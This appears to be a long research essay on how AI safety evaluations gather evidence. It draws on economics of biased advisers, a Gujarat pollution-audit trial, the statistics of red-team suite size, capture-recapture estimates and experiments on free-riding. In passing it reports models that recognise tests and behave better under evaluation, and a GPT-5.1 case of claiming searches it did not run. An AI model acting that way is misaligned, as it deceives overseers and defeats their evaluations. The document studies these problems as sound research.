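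This doesn't support choosing a tester who leans towards good news to keep a client. Che and Kartik distinguish advisers who disagree about the facts from advisers who agree about the facts but want a different decision. Advisers of the second kind have no reason to expect evidence to favour the decision they want. When the adviser and the decision-maker both see whatever evidence turns up, such an adviser searches no harder than a neutral one, and Che and Kartik find no clear benefit in choosing them. In AI, their argument supports bringing in an evaluator who sincerely believes a developer's model is more dangerous than the developer thinks.

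A rule that forces people to reveal everything they find can also make them search less. In *Investment in Concealable Information*, Xu and Suen (2012) point out that someone who only wants to sway an audience gains nothing on average from evidence they must reveal whatever it shows. In the worked example, the neutral test raises the estimated chance of a failure from 20% to 100% in 18% of cases and lowers it to 2.4% in the rest, so the average stays at 20%. Xu and Suen find that more freedom to conceal evidence can lead to more of it being disclosed. AI developers also test to find flaws they can fix, so a full-disclosure rule would probably discourage them less than it does the people in the model.

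### Paying people to take sides

*Advocates* (Dewatripont and Tirole, 1999) defends bias with a different argument, based on pay. *Sequential Advocacy* (Beniers, Dur and Swank, 2003) explains that argument and extends it. An employer can often verify the decision that came out of an inquiry more easily than the quality of the evidence, so it has to tie pay to the decision.

Suppose a regulator can tighten a rule, loosen it or leave it alone. It hires one investigator to look for evidence on both sides, and pays a fee only if the rule changes in either direction. A search on either side finds evidence half the time. An investigator who searches one side has a 50% chance of the fee. Searching both sides also gives a 50% chance, because if both searches succeed, the evidence cancels out and the rule stays as it is. The second search therefore doesn't raise the investigator's expected pay, however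 large the fee.

Now suppose the regulator hires two advocates, one for each side, and pays each only if the decision goes its way. An advocate who searches wins when it finds something and its opponent doesn't, which happens a quarter of the time. If a search costs $10,000, a fee of $40,000 is enough to make it worth doing, so both sides of the question get a proper search.

Beniers and colleagues show that when evidence can come out early, an advocate stops searching if the other finds something in the first round, because the best it can then do is keep the rule unchanged, which pays nothing. The regulator can pay for that outcome too, but then it will sometimes pay advocates who did no work. Or it can hire the advocates one after the other and set the second one's fee once it knows what the first has found. This saves money but either takes longer or leaves less time for each search.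 If AI evaluators worked under this system, with one team looking for evidence of danger and another for evidence of safety, early publication by either could end the other's search.

### When more biased experts join

Even without fees, biased experts can discourage one another from searching for information. *Investment in concealable information by biased experts* (Kartik, Lee and Suen, 2017) studies several experts who each decide how much to search and then what to reveal. Adding an expert makes each of the others search less, whether the new expert shares their bias or opposes it.

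Suppose, as a simplified example, that an expert wants a government to believe that a model is safe. Given good evidence, the government would put the chance that the model is safe at 80%. If the expert reports nothing, the government becomes suspicious and puts it at 40%, so good evidence is worth 40 points to the expert. Now add a second source that settles the question half the time. If the expert skips a search that would have produced the good evidence, the second source will still raise the government's estimate to 80% half the time, so the estimate will average 60% instead of 40%. The search is now worth only 20 points to the expert.

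The effect resembles free-riding, but it also occurs between opponents, who have no shared goal that one could leave the other to pursue. It works through the government and doesn't depend on experts seeing each other's results, so keeping evaluators' findings from one another wouldn't stop it. Kartik and colleagues conclude that a decision maker may do better with one biased expert than with several less informed ones, even if some of those have the opposite bias.

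The result relies on the assumption that a change in the decision maker's belief matters to each expert in strict proportion to its size, so a move from 10% to 20% matters as much as one from 80% to 90%. This fits a company seeking a good reputation better than it fits one that must get under a fixed limit before releasing a model. Nobody has tested the effect on AI evaluators.

*Multi-Sender Disclosure with Costs* (Kartik, Lee and Suen, 2026), a later paper by the same three economists, studies what experts reveal once they have their evidence. If revealing evidence costs more than hiding it, for example because it gives away trade secrets, adding an expert leads the others to reveal less. If hiding it costs more, adding an expert leads them to reveal more. The paper's example of a cost of hiding is the $70 million that the US road safety regulator fined Honda in 2015 for failing to report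 hundreds of claims of death and injury over 11 years. Anyone who plans to add evaluators therefore has a reason to first make hiding evidence cost more than revealing it.

### The pollution auditors of Gujarat

The best evidence that a change of rules can reduce bias comes from an experiment with factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996 the state has required its more polluting plants to submit a yearly audit. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor, who visited three times a year to measure pollution. On paper, an auditor could work for the same plant for at most three years in a row and could lose its licence for a false report.

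Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, ran a two-year trial with the state's pollution regulator. It covered 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. A random 233 of them came under new rules, and the other 240 carried on as before. Under the new rules:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
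- Auditors got a flat fee of 45,000 rupees from a central fund, enough to cover the cost of the work.
- Engineers from independent colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings, usually within a few weeks and without warning.
- In the second year, the more accurate half of the auditors got 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter got 35,000.

Towards the end of the second year, the engineers also repeated readings at a sample of plants under the old rules to check how accurate those auditors' reports were. The auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the legal limit for particulates, an air pollutant, while the engineers found that 59% did. The auditors reported 73% of plants as being between 75% and 100% of the limit, but the engineers found only 19% in that range.

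If every violation the auditors reported was real, these figures imply that they reported about one in eight violations. A clean audit then lowered the chance that a plant was over the particulate limit from 59% to 56%. Even someone who knew the size of the bias and corrected for it perfectly would have learned almost nothing from a clean audit.

Under the old rules, auditors falsely reported 29% of readings across all pollutants as within the limit. The new rules cut this by about 80%, to roughly 5%. Some auditors worked under both sets of rules at the same time and reported more honestly at the plants under the new ones, so the improvement didn't come from hiring better people. Even under the new rules, however, auditors reported 39% of plants as just below the particulate limit, while the engineers found 14% there.

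The plants responded by polluting less. Six months after the last audits, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at the plants under the new rules, with most of the fall in water pollution. J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution* puts the reduction at 28%. The reduction came almost entirely from the dirtiest plants, which had the most to lose from an honest report because the regulator reserved its harshest penalties for them. The share of readings within the legal limits hardly changed. Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimate that the new rules cost $1,300 per plant and brought benefits of $7,300. Gujarat adopted random assignment across the state in 2015, using software so that neither the auditors nor the regulator can choose who audits each plant.

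The trial can't show which of the new rules mattered most, because the researchers introduced them as a package. Reported pollution jumped at the treated plants just when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus had its own effect. Two years is also too short to tell whether the engineers who repeated the readings would eventually have colluded with the auditors.

AI evaluators could copy parts of this design, such as the central fund and the random checks, although there are far fewer of them to assign and each needs much longer than a day to learn a model. A factory's emissions stay roughly the same for a few weeks, so a second reading can show whether the first was reported honestly, but a developer can change a model between tests, so a second evaluator would need access to the same version.

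Gujarat also had tests that nobody ran, and under the old audit rules they accounted for part of what looked like biased reporting. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit under those rules, but a full set of measurements at a textile plant, the most common kind in the trial, cost about 40,000. Duflo and colleagues conclude that auditors often skipped measurements and presumably based the figures on something else. Higher fees and random checks gave auditors the money and a reason to take the readings.

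This worked because everyone knew which readings an audit should contain. The regulations listed the pollutants, and the engineers measured the same ones in the same places as the auditors. If a plant had been releasing a poison that wasn't on the list, both an honest auditor and the engineer who came to check would have missed it.

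## What does a clean result on a shared test suite leave unknown?

The neutral tester in the earlier example caught 90% of failures, but a real test suite catches common failures nearly every time and rare ones hardly ever. A clean result, where someone ran the test and found no failure, can therefore be strong evidence about one danger and almost no evidence about another. It is no evidence about a danger that none of the prompts could have triggered.

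### How rare a failure can a suite catch?

Suppose that 1 in every 1,000 prompts people send to a model triggers a certain failure. An evaluator that tries *n* fresh prompts, drawn at random, misses the failure with probability

(1 − *p*)^*n*

where *p* is the failure rate, here 0.001. A thousand prompts miss it 37% of the time, and 5,000 prompts miss it 0.7% of the time.

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, applied this formula to eight widely used suites, ranging from 250 to 2,100 prompts. The table shows the chance that a suite of a given size finds nothing, and how many prompts would reduce that chance to 5%.

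| How often the failure occurs | 250 prompts | 520 prompts | 2,100 prompts | Prompts needed for 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 8% | 0.5% | under 0.1% | 299 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 78% | 59% | 12% | 2,995 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 97.5% | 95% | 81% | 29,956 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 99.8% | 99.5% | 98% | 299,572 |

Seven of the eight suites are large enough to detect a failure that occurs once in 100 prompts, but none is large enough to detect one that occurs once in 1,000. To detect the rarest failures in the table, the largest suite would have to be over 140 times its size. Kaur assumed these failure rates and took only the number of prompts from each suite, so the audit doesn't measure how good the prompts are. The largest suite, a version of SafetyBench, consists of multiple-choice questions, and its makers removed questions with highly sensitive words, so it would probably miss more failures than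 the table implies.

A clean result puts an upper limit on the failure rate. After 520 clean prompts, an evaluator can be 95% confident that the rate is below 0.57%. For a product that answers a million prompts a day, that limit still allows up to 5,700 failures a day.

Kaur defines the evidential ceiling of a test as the largest factor by which one result could change the odds that a model is dangerous, given the testing budget. Take a dangerous model that fails at rate *p* and an acceptable one that fails half as often. A clean result multiplies the odds that the model is the dangerous one by

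[(1 − *p*) / (1 − *p*/2)]^*n*

A clean result on 520 prompts lowers a 50% prior probability of danger to 7% when *p* is 1 in 100, but only to 44% when *p* is 1 in 1,000 and 49% when it is 1 in 10,000. With 100,000 prompts, no clean result can halve the odds of danger if failures are rarer than about 1 in 72,000. Analysing the same answers more cleverly can't raise this limit on the evidence, because it adds no information about the model.

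A skilled red team can learn much more from each attempt. In one of Kaur's examples, a red team's campaign breaks 90% of dangerous models and 10% of acceptable ones. If the campaign fails, the odds of danger fall by a factor of nine, a reduction that would take about 4,400 clean prompts at the 1-in-1,000 rate. But if the same team also breaks 85% of acceptable models, its failure cuts the odds by only a third. An evaluator can measure the success rate on dangerous models by running the campaign on a model it already knows to be dangerous. Kaur says that laboratories routinely build such models but almost never report this rate.

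### Five organisations, one suite

If five organisations each test a model with their own 1,000 fresh prompts, 5,000 in total, there is a 0.7% chance that they all miss a failure that occurs on 1 in 1,000 prompts. If they all use the same 1,000 prompts, and the model always gives the same answer to the same prompt, the chance is 37%, the same as for one organisation, because either all five find the failure or none does. A reader who mistook five clean reports on the shared prompts for independent results would underestimate the chance that the failure was missed by a factor of about 55.

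Rerunning a suite can catch failures that the first run missed, because models don't always give the same answer to the same prompt. In *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured*, Encarnación, Behzad and colleagues (2026) put 401 multiple-choice questions from two suites to one of OpenAI's models, three times under each of four sets of conditions. Under the least consistent conditions, 21% of the questions got different answers across the three runs. If 1 prompt in 500 can trigger a failure, but only half the time, the average failure rate is 1 in 1,000. Five runs of the same 1,000 prompts would then miss the failure 14% of the time, compared with 37% for a single run and about 0.7% for five fresh sets of 1,000 prompts.

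Prompts within a suite can also resemble one another, because authors often write many from one template. Kaur uses a standard correction from survey statistics, which treats *n* prompts as

*n* / [1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*]

independent ones, where *m* is the number of prompts in each group of similar ones and *ρ* is how strongly their results correlate. A suite of 520 prompts in groups of 25, with a correlation of 0.1, is worth about 153 independent prompts. Five identical runs are the extreme case, with *m* = 5 and *ρ* = 1, and their 5,000 prompts are worth 1,000. (The correction is approximate for failures this rare.)

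Evaluators who run the same suite often access the model in the same way. Most use the API, which lets software send prompts to a model, while most people use the chat app, which adds its own instructions, moderation and web search. Encarnación and colleagues compared the two. On SafetyBench questions without web search, the API was right 88.5% of the time and the app 85.9%. With search on, the app did better, scoring 84.4% to the API's 80.6%. Answers from the API and the app also differed from each other 14% to 30% more often than repeated answers from the less consistent of the two did. These are quiz scores for one company's product and don't measure dangerous behaviour. Still, if five evaluators all use the API with search off, none of them has tested the product that most people use.

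A model may also behave differently because it recognises the test. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) warn in the *International AI Safety Report* that this has become more common and could let dangerous capabilities go undetected. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) at OpenAI asked a model to sort conversations into tests and real use. The model labelled at least 98.9% of conversations from every traditional type of test as tests, but only 5.4% of real conversations. If a model behaves better whenever it recognises a test, every evaluator who uses a recognisable suite gets the same misleading result, and adding more prompts of the same kind won't correct it.

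### Prompts from real users

The 1-in-1,000 failure rate above referred to prompts that people actually send, which differ from the prompts in test suites. Kaur compared two popular suites, AdvBench and HarmBench, with 9,089 real questions to chatbots and found that the suites' prompts were about three times as similar to one another as to the real questions. Without an argument linking suite prompts to real ones, a clean result on the suites sets no limit on how often the model fails in use. The comparison covers only ordinary users. The suites may resemble what real attackers send, but Kaur knows of no large public collection of attacks to check that against.

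Williams and colleagues avoid the problem by testing on real conversations. They take conversations with an earlier model, remove identifying details, cut each one off after a user's message and have the new model write the next reply. They then check the replies for known and unknown kinds of misbehaviour. Looking back at GPT-5.1, they found that the method would have revealed "calculator hacking" before release. The model was using its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search, and no existing category covered that.

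That is a single success, and they already knew what had happened when they went looking for it. The method also badly underestimated how common calculator hacking would be in GPT-5.4, forecasting 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies when the real figure was 35.2. The conversations excluded business customers, API users and anyone who had attached a file. Williams and colleagues point out that a failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations is unlikely to turn up in a simulation of 1 million. By the formula above, the chance of missing it is about 90%.

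Outside evaluators can do something similar without OpenAI's data. Williams and colleagues repeated the exercise with WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024. Failure rates estimated from WildChat were typically off by a factor of 2.4, compared with 1.75 for those estimated from recent private data. Five evaluators could each draw a different sample from WildChat to avoid repeating one another's prompts, but they would all miss anything WildChat's users never asked about.

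### Searching a list and extending it

Every test suite reflects its author's decisions about what counts as harm. *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* (Gaikwad, 2026) separates two jobs that evaluators often treat as one. The first is to search thoroughly within a fixed list of harms, attacks and settings, which automated attackers now do faster and more cheaply than people. The second is to add to the list. Gaikwad uses "threat-model coverage gap" to mean the difference between the people a list was written for and the people who use the system.

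Cryptography had such a gap in the early 1990s. Academics judged a system by its mathematics, and their proofs were sound, but when the security researcher Ross Anderson studied fraud at cash machines, he found that almost all of it came from badly built systems and from criminals who exploited human procedures. Automated codebreaking improved for decades, but Gaikwad notes that it never produced the attacks that work out a secret key from how long a calculation takes. People working outside the field's usual concerns discovered those attacks.

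To see whether AI has a similar gap, Gaikwad gave an open model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, 75 harmful requests from HarmBench in English and in machine translations into Hindi, Swahili, Bengali, Yoruba and Tagalog. Another AI model rated none of the 75 English answers as unsafe, compared with 35 of the 375 answers (9.3%) in the other five languages.

The difference is probably real, but its size is uncertain. The English result is compatible with a true rate of up to about 4%. The 375 prompts are 75 requests in five translations, so they amount to fewer than 375 independent tests, and Gaikwad's significance test doesn't account for this. No Yoruba speaker checked the Yoruba answers. The model is also small and far behind the current frontier.

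The experiment also tests only part of the argument. Its requests were already on HarmBench's list, so it shows that a familiar harm can be missed in an unfamiliar setting, but it doesn't uncover an unlisted harm. Gaikwad argues that automation can't find unlisted harms, because noticing what is missing takes familiarity with a place or a group of users. Calculator hacking is some evidence against that, since the audit that would have caught it was automated and didn't start with a category for it. But real users had supplied the situations in which it appeared. Perhaps an automated search can extend a list once someone has supplied the right situations, but those situations would still have to be found.

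Developers can add harms to the list after release, when users report them. Gaikwad accepts that this partly works, but says incident databases rely mostly on English-language news, so the reports are likely to have the same gaps as the tests.

### Estimating how many failures remain

Two teams that search separately can use a method called capture-recapture to estimate how many failures both have missed. Ecologists use it to estimate the number of fish in a lake. They catch some, mark them, put them back, and later see what share of a second catch has marks.

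If one team finds 30 failures and another finds 20, with 12 in common, the first team has found 60% of the second team's failures. If the second team's findings are a fair sample of all the failures, the first team has found 60% of those too, so there are about 50 in all. Together the teams have found 38, which leaves about 12 that neither found. Multiplying the number that only the first team found (18) by the number that only the second found (8), then dividing by the number that both found (12), gives the same answer. *Capture-recapture analysis of all-cause mortality data in Bohol, Philippines* used this formula to estimate how many deaths were missing from both official and church records. In the two-team example, the counts are small enough that the standard error is about six, so the true total could well be 45 or 55.

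Now suppose the first team gives its test suite to the second. The second team again finds 20 failures, but this time the first team also found 18 of them.

| | Separate searches | Shared suite |
|---|---|---|
| Failures the teams find between them | 38 | 32 |
| Estimated total | 50 | 33 |
| Estimated number still unfound | 12 | 1 |
| Number still unfound if the true total is 50 | 12 | 18 |

The teams have found fewer failures than before, yet the estimate implies that they have almost finished.

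*Recapture or Precapture?* (Jones, Hickman and colleagues, 2014) describes the same problem in estimates of how many people in England use heroin or crack cocaine. The estimates compare lists from treatment services, the police and probation. But the police and probation refer people to treatment, so a person can be on two lists just because they were referred. The paper calls these people "precaptured", and their presence on a second list gives no information about how many people are on neither. Four statistical models fitted the data perfectly and gave totals ranging from 288,000 to 927,000. Only knowledge of how the services work could help in choosing among them.

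AI evaluators could correct for some of this, but only if they recorded where each finding came from. For example, 15 of the second team's 20 failures might have come from the shared suite and five from its own independent search, with three of those five also on the first team's list. The estimate from those five alone would be 30 × 5/3, which is again 50. That estimate is fragile, because one more match would lower it to 38 and one fewer would raise it to 75.

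Teams that share nothing can still overlap too much, because they all find the easy failures. Software engineers have used capture-recapture since 1992 to estimate the faults their inspections missed, as Ahrefors, Thelin and colleagues (2004) recount in *Capture-recapture in software inspections after 10 years research*. *Quantitative evaluation of capture-recapture models to control software inspections* found that no version of the method was accurate enough with fewer than four inspectors, and that the method substantially underestimated the remaining faults. It overestimates them if teams divide the work so that they rarely find the same ones. *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded* (Theodoro, 2026) cites a study that used the method to estimate how complete a security audit of a language model was, treating each way of auditing as a separate catch.

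The Good-Turing estimate, which the statistician I. J. Good published in 1953, gives the chance that the next test will reveal a new type of failure. It equals the number of types that have appeared exactly once, divided by the number of tests. If 2,000 tests have produced ten types of failure that appeared only once, the chance is 0.5%. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) presents a version that lets a developer check the figure after every test and stop when it is low enough. In a trial on records of people using AI coding agents, it took an average of 3,045 sessions to establish that fewer than 1 in 10 further sessions would show a new type of failure.

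A shared suite can make this estimate useless. If five organisations run the same prompts on a model that answers consistently, and then pool their results, every failure they find appears at least five times. None appears exactly once, so the estimate is zero, however many failures remain undiscovered.

### Failures outside everyone's reach

Both methods assume that the searchers had some chance of finding each failure. Suppose a model has 20 further failures that appear only in Yoruba, and neither team tests in Yoruba. The teams will still find 30 and 20 failures, with 12 in common, and the formula will still give 50, although the total is now 70. If the same two teams do more testing without adding Yoruba, their estimate will become more precise but stay near 50.

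The Good-Turing estimate has the same limit, because it predicts the next test only if that test comes from the same source as the earlier ones. The estimate also depends on what the scorer counts as a failure. A scorer who had never thought of calculator hacking might pass every example of it, and those sessions would be counted as clean. Li and colleagues add that their method doesn't account for how bad a failure is. A failure too rare to appear in any feasible sample could still do enormous harm.

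An evaluator with a different method can at least show that an estimate was too low. If the first two teams expect 12 more failures and a team of Yoruba speakers then finds 20, the estimate must have left out failures that the first two couldn't reach. A clean result from the Yoruba speakers would be less informative, since it wouldn't show what a team working in Hausa might find.

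## Do people search less when they can see others' results?

Finding a failure that everyone else has missed usually means testing something the others haven't tried. Experiments suggest that people often become less willing to do that once they can see others' results. The experiments also suggest that people free-ride less than economic theory predicts, and that sharing sometimes improves the work enough to make up for a narrower search. None of them studied AI safety evaluators, so how much each one applies depends on how closely it matches the evaluators' situation.

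### A good find can end the search

Hoelzemann, Manso and colleagues (2024), in *The Streetlight Effect in Data-Driven Exploration*, studied what people do when they know of one option that is good but not the best. The title refers to the parable of someone who searches under a streetlight because the light is there.

In their game, groups of five players chose among five mountains, each hiding a cheap topaz (60% chance), a ruby (20%) or a diamond (20%). Players took turns picking a mountain, saw everything the group had uncovered, and picked again. A player earned the full value of each gem they picked, even if others picked it too. In some rounds, everyone could see what one mountain held before they started.

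An example from the paper's theory section, with slightly different odds, shows the temptation to take a known gem instead of exploring. Suppose five players each pick twice from mountains whose gems are worth 0, 6 or 15, with chances of 70%, 10% and 20%, and everyone can see a gem worth 6. A player who takes that gem twice earns 12. A player who first tries an unknown mountain expects 3.6 from it and 7.8 from the second pick, which has a 20% chance of being worth 15 and is otherwise worth 6. That totals 11.4, which is 0.6 less than taking the known gem twice. But exploring would raise the other four players' expected earnings by 1.8 each, or 7.2 in total, because they could all use the discovery. Nobody explores, so everyone earns 12. If they had seen no gem at the start, the five would have spread out and earned about 14.6 each.

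The 180 participants behaved much as the theory predicts. When groups could see a ruby, the share of unknown mountains they explored was 39 percentage points lower than when they could see nothing. In rounds that contained a diamond, they were 56 percentage points less likely to find it. Their earnings were only about 5% lower, because a ruby is still valuable. Seeing a topaz made no significant difference, and when a diamond was visible, nearly everyone went straight to it.

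Competition weakened the effect. When only the first three players to choose a mountain earned anything from it, a visible ruby cut exploration by 20 points instead of 39. When only the first player earned anything, the ruby had no effect, because everyone had to spread out anyway. AI evaluators would have a similar incentive to spread out if the first to report a failure got all the credit for finding it.

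Hoelzemann and colleagues then looked for the same pattern in research on the genes that cause human diseases. They used a database that scores the evidence linking each gene to each disease, and sorted the links into weak, medium and strong, counting a strong link as a breakthrough. They compared diseases whose best link found before 2000 was medium with diseases whose links found by then were all weak.

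Their headline result is that diseases with a promising early lead were 16 percentage points less likely to have a breakthrough. In the full sample, the estimate is 10.5 points, with an average delay of 1.7 years. It is 16.5 points among the quarter of diseases with the fewest researchers. Among the quarter with the most, the effect was not significant, but the estimate is too imprecise to rule out a large one.

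One objection is that some diseases may have a medium gene and nothing better to find. Hoelzemann and colleagues answer this in two ways. First, they use the fact that researchers tend to start with genes that humans share with mice, because those are cheaper to study. Whether the shared genes include medium leads for a given disease is largely an accident. Using only that accidental variation, they estimate a 60-point drop in the chance of a breakthrough. This probably exaggerates the harm, because the comparison group includes diseases that already had their breakthrough before 2000. Second, and more convincingly, they find that the number of new genes studied for a disease fell by 24% of its average in the years after researchers found a medium gene, and that it had not been falling beforehand.

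For AI evaluators, the equivalent of a ruby might be a test suite that reliably finds moderately serious failures in each new model. Evaluators who run it will have something to report, while those who try a new method may find nothing. If the comparison holds, publishing a fairly good method narrows the search more than publishing dead ends, which has little effect. The comparison fits evaluators who reuse a suite on successive models better than it fits several evaluators testing the same model, because everyone who finds a ruby gets its full value, but the fifth report of the same flaw in the same model is worth very little.

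### A contest with open and closed work

Boudreau and Lakhani (2015), in *“Open” disclosure of innovations, incentives and follow-on reuse*, ran a field experiment with 733 programmers and scientists on TopCoder, a website that hosts programming contests. The task came from Harvard Medical School. Participants had two weeks to write software that could identify the gene segments making up each of 100,000 genetic sequences, as quickly and accurately as possible.

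Boudreau and Lakhani randomly divided the participants into three groups. In one, everybody's code stayed hidden until the end, though scores and rankings were visible throughout. In another, anyone in the group could open any submission as soon as it came in. The third group hid its code for the first week and shared it in the second. Three experts then read all the submissions and recorded which of ten basic techniques each one combined. Each distinct combination counted as one approach.

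| | Code hidden until the end | Hidden for one week, then shared | Shared immediately |
|---|---|---|---|
| People assigned | 245 | 244 | 244 |
| People who submitted anything | 46 | 43 | 33 |
| Submissions | 319 | 236 | 99 |
| Distinct approaches | 27 | 25 | 19 |
| Best final score | 71 | 83 | 100 |
| Median final score | 13 | 24 | 11 |

When code was shared immediately, 28% fewer people took part than when it stayed hidden. Those who did made three submissions each instead of seven and reported working 10 hours instead of 14. As a group, they tried 30% fewer approaches.

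Yet the group that could see each other's code produced by far the best software. Nearly everyone in it who submitted code had first read other people's, an average of 34 submissions each, and their scores rose together as they improved on the leading solutions. The gains went to the top scorers, and the group's median score was slightly lower than the hidden-code group's.

Sharing seems to have narrowed the search mainly by reducing the number of attempts. The immediate-sharing group produced a new approach for about every five submissions, compared with one for every twelve in the group that hid its code, so its members weren't simply copying. But Boudreau and Lakhani do find signs of convergence. Each participant in the sharing group tried slightly fewer approaches, and every submission used one that turned out to be in the better half of all those in the experiment, because participants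 could see which ideas were failing and avoid them.

The prize rules complicate the comparison. Each group had the same total prize money, but with immediate sharing half of it went to people whose code the winners had built on. First prize was therefore half as large, which could explain some of the drop in participation. Each set of rules also had only one contest. Boudreau and Lakhani warn that the better performance under sharing may not carry over to other problems.

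This result may carry over to some AI testing. A red team that wants to turn a crude attack into a reliable one is in much the same position as the programmers and would probably do better by working openly. But a contest needs only one excellent solution, while safety evaluators want to find every serious failure, including those that only an unpopular method would find. For them, the drop from 27 approaches to 19 could matter more than the rise in the top score. The group that waited a week before sharing kept almost all the variety and still beat the top score of the group that never shared.

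### Free-riding in the laboratory

People who see others' results may search less because they already know the answer, rather than because they are free-riding. In *Bandits in the lab*, Hoelzemann and Klein (2021) designed an experiment to distinguish these two explanations, based on Keller and colleagues' two-lever model.

In an experiment in Sydney, 100 people chose between a safe button that paid 10 points a second and a risky one that was equally likely to be good or bad. A good one paid 2,500 points at random moments, on average every 100 seconds. A bad one never paid. People played in groups of two or three and could always see what the others chose and earned. In half of the groups, the members' risky buttons were either all good or all bad, so each person could learn from the others. In the rest, each person's risky button was independently good or bad, so people could learn nothing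 about their own button from the others' results.

In Hoelzemann and Klein's experiment, people in pairs used the risky button 59% of the time when they could learn from each other and 82% when they couldn't. That gap alone doesn't prove free-riding, because someone who sees two people fail should lose hope sooner than someone who sees one. Hoelzemann and Klein therefore compared people with equally good reason for hope, at moments when the evidence put the chance of a good button between 23% and about 35%. In that range, someone alone should keep trying, but someone in a group may be tempted to let a colleague do it. Participants in that range used the risky button 51% of the time if they could learn from others and 78% if they couldn't.

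People also earned more when they could learn from each other. Two people who each search half the time gather about as much evidence as one person who searches all the time, so each member of a pair knew more than someone searching alone.

Part of the drop in searching is hard to explain as calculated free-riding. Participants who could learn from each other also searched less near the start than those who couldn't (68% against 90% in pairs), when even a selfish player does best to search. Perhaps they understood that they could rely on others but misjudged when doing so would benefit them. In pairs, the drop was significantly larger at the stage where theory predicts free-riding, but in groups of three it was about as large at both stages.

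The result was very different when partners shared the reward. In Brütt (2025), *How teams overcome free-riding in strategic experimentation*, 384 students worked in pairs over 30 rounds, with a new partner each time. In the main version, each pair had one project, which was equally likely to be good or bad. Each partner chose how much of a budget to invest in it, and if there was no breakthrough, both could invest again. A breakthrough paid each partner €13.

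Theory predicts that people will invest less if their partner can see how much they put in. When a visible effort fails, the partner concludes that the project is probably bad and gives up, so it is better to invest less at first. The predicted first-stage investment was 34% of the budget when hidden and 10% when visible. But students actually invested 61% when hidden and 71% when visible.

Players' answers to questions during the game show that they expected a visible failure to discourage their partner, and it did. They invested heavily anyway, and Brütt thinks they were setting an example. The difference between 61% and 71% is borderline statistically significant, so the firmer result is that both figures were far above the prediction, though still below the 100% that would have been best for the pair.

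Government institutes that test a model together and share the credit may resemble Brütt's pairs. Developers that each look after their own product are closer to the players in Sydney, who kept what they earned. Brütt's experiment suggests that evaluators might work harder if they could see how much work others were putting in, which most system cards don't make clear. It doesn't show that publishing findings is harmless, because it varied whether partners could see each other's effort, not whether they could see a success.

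People also buy more information than theory predicts. Kübler and Weizsäcker (2004), in *Limited Depth of Reasoning and Failure of Cascade Formation in the Laboratory*, ran a game like the one with Ann, Bob and Carol, except that players had to pay a small amount for their evidence. In theory, only the first player should buy any and everyone else should copy, but players bought far too much.

Kübler and Weizsäcker estimate that players could follow only short chains of reasoning about what others knew and why they acted. Players seem to have overestimated how often earlier players made mistakes. This error helps a group that wants more searching, because each piece of information a player bought was new evidence. An AI evaluator who distrusts a colleague's result may instead rerun the same test suite, which is less useful.

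Seeing others' results can also help a group search well. In *Collaborative Learning in Networks*, Mason and Watts (2012) had groups of 16 people search a map online for the spot with the highest payoff, with each person able to see the results of a few others. On average, people who shared results did better than people who searched alone. Groups also did better when information could reach everyone in a few steps than when it spread slowly. Mason and Watts had thought slow networks might do better, because the map had a high peak that was hard to find and earlier work suggested that slow networks would be better at finding it. As in the programming contest, success meant finding the best spot, and a spot's payoff did not fall when more people chose it.

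### AI agents that can see one another

AI agents already do some of the work of red teams, so it matters whether they behave as people do. Jha, Kleiman-Weiner and Jaques (2026), in *From Solo to Social Learning*, had groups of ten agents play 25 simulated slot machines with different average payoffs for 100 rounds. In some groups, before choosing a machine, an agent could use part of a fixed computation allowance to see the last choice of another agent in the group and what it earned.

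The clearest results came from GPT-OSS-20B, a small open model from OpenAI. In 93% of the cases Jha and colleagues could compare, the machine one of its agents copied was better than the best one that agent had found alone. But the groups settled on a few good machines early and stopped trying the others. They earned 21% less than groups of agents working alone, and about half as much for each unit of computation. Two other small models earned about as much with copying as without it, but used more computation. A simple algorithm with a fixed rule for when to look at others' results earned more than the same algorithm working alone, so the language models were making poor use of useful information.

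Jha and colleagues then forced some independent search. On a random 15% of turns, an agent couldn't look at others and had to choose a machine that it had neither tried nor seen anyone use. This made the GPT-OSS groups try an average of 1.3 more of the 25 machines, but they still had no reliable advantage over solo agents under the same rule. The study measured performance only by what the agents earned. An evaluator looking for failures would value a wider search in itself, so the small increase in machines tried is more worrying than the lack of a reliable advantage in earnings.

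A second experiment, using larger models, let groups of five agents write and revise their own instructions and copy each other's. Agents that could copy were no more accurate than agents working alone with the same amount of computation, but their instructions had far fewer separate origins. By the end, the instructions of all five copying GPT-OSS-120B agents typically descended from a single early revision, whereas those of five solo agents had nearly five origins. If such agents were testing a model for safety, five reports from them might contain little more independent evidence than one.

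When Jha and colleagues allowed each agent exactly four looks at others' work, one of the two models did better with the looks spread over the whole run than with all four near the start. Later in the run, the other agents had produced more work to copy. The second model showed a similar pattern, but it wasn't statistically significant.

Keeping agents' searches independent may also take effort. *Frontier LLM Agents Voluntarily Communicate (Similar to Human Social Learning)* (2026) reports that agents with separate goals passed information to each other through shared files without being told to cooperate, and performed better as a result. An evaluator who wants ten independent searches from ten agents would therefore have to make sure the agents can't write to the same place.

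In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) studied a different reason why a group might leave a danger unexamined. They compared single agents with teams of nine, all running on Anthropic's Claude models. One task was to write a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The instructions asked for a program that caught at least 95% of cases and kept the average cost below $1,000 a patient. Meeting both targets was impossible, so the agents had to choose which mattered more.

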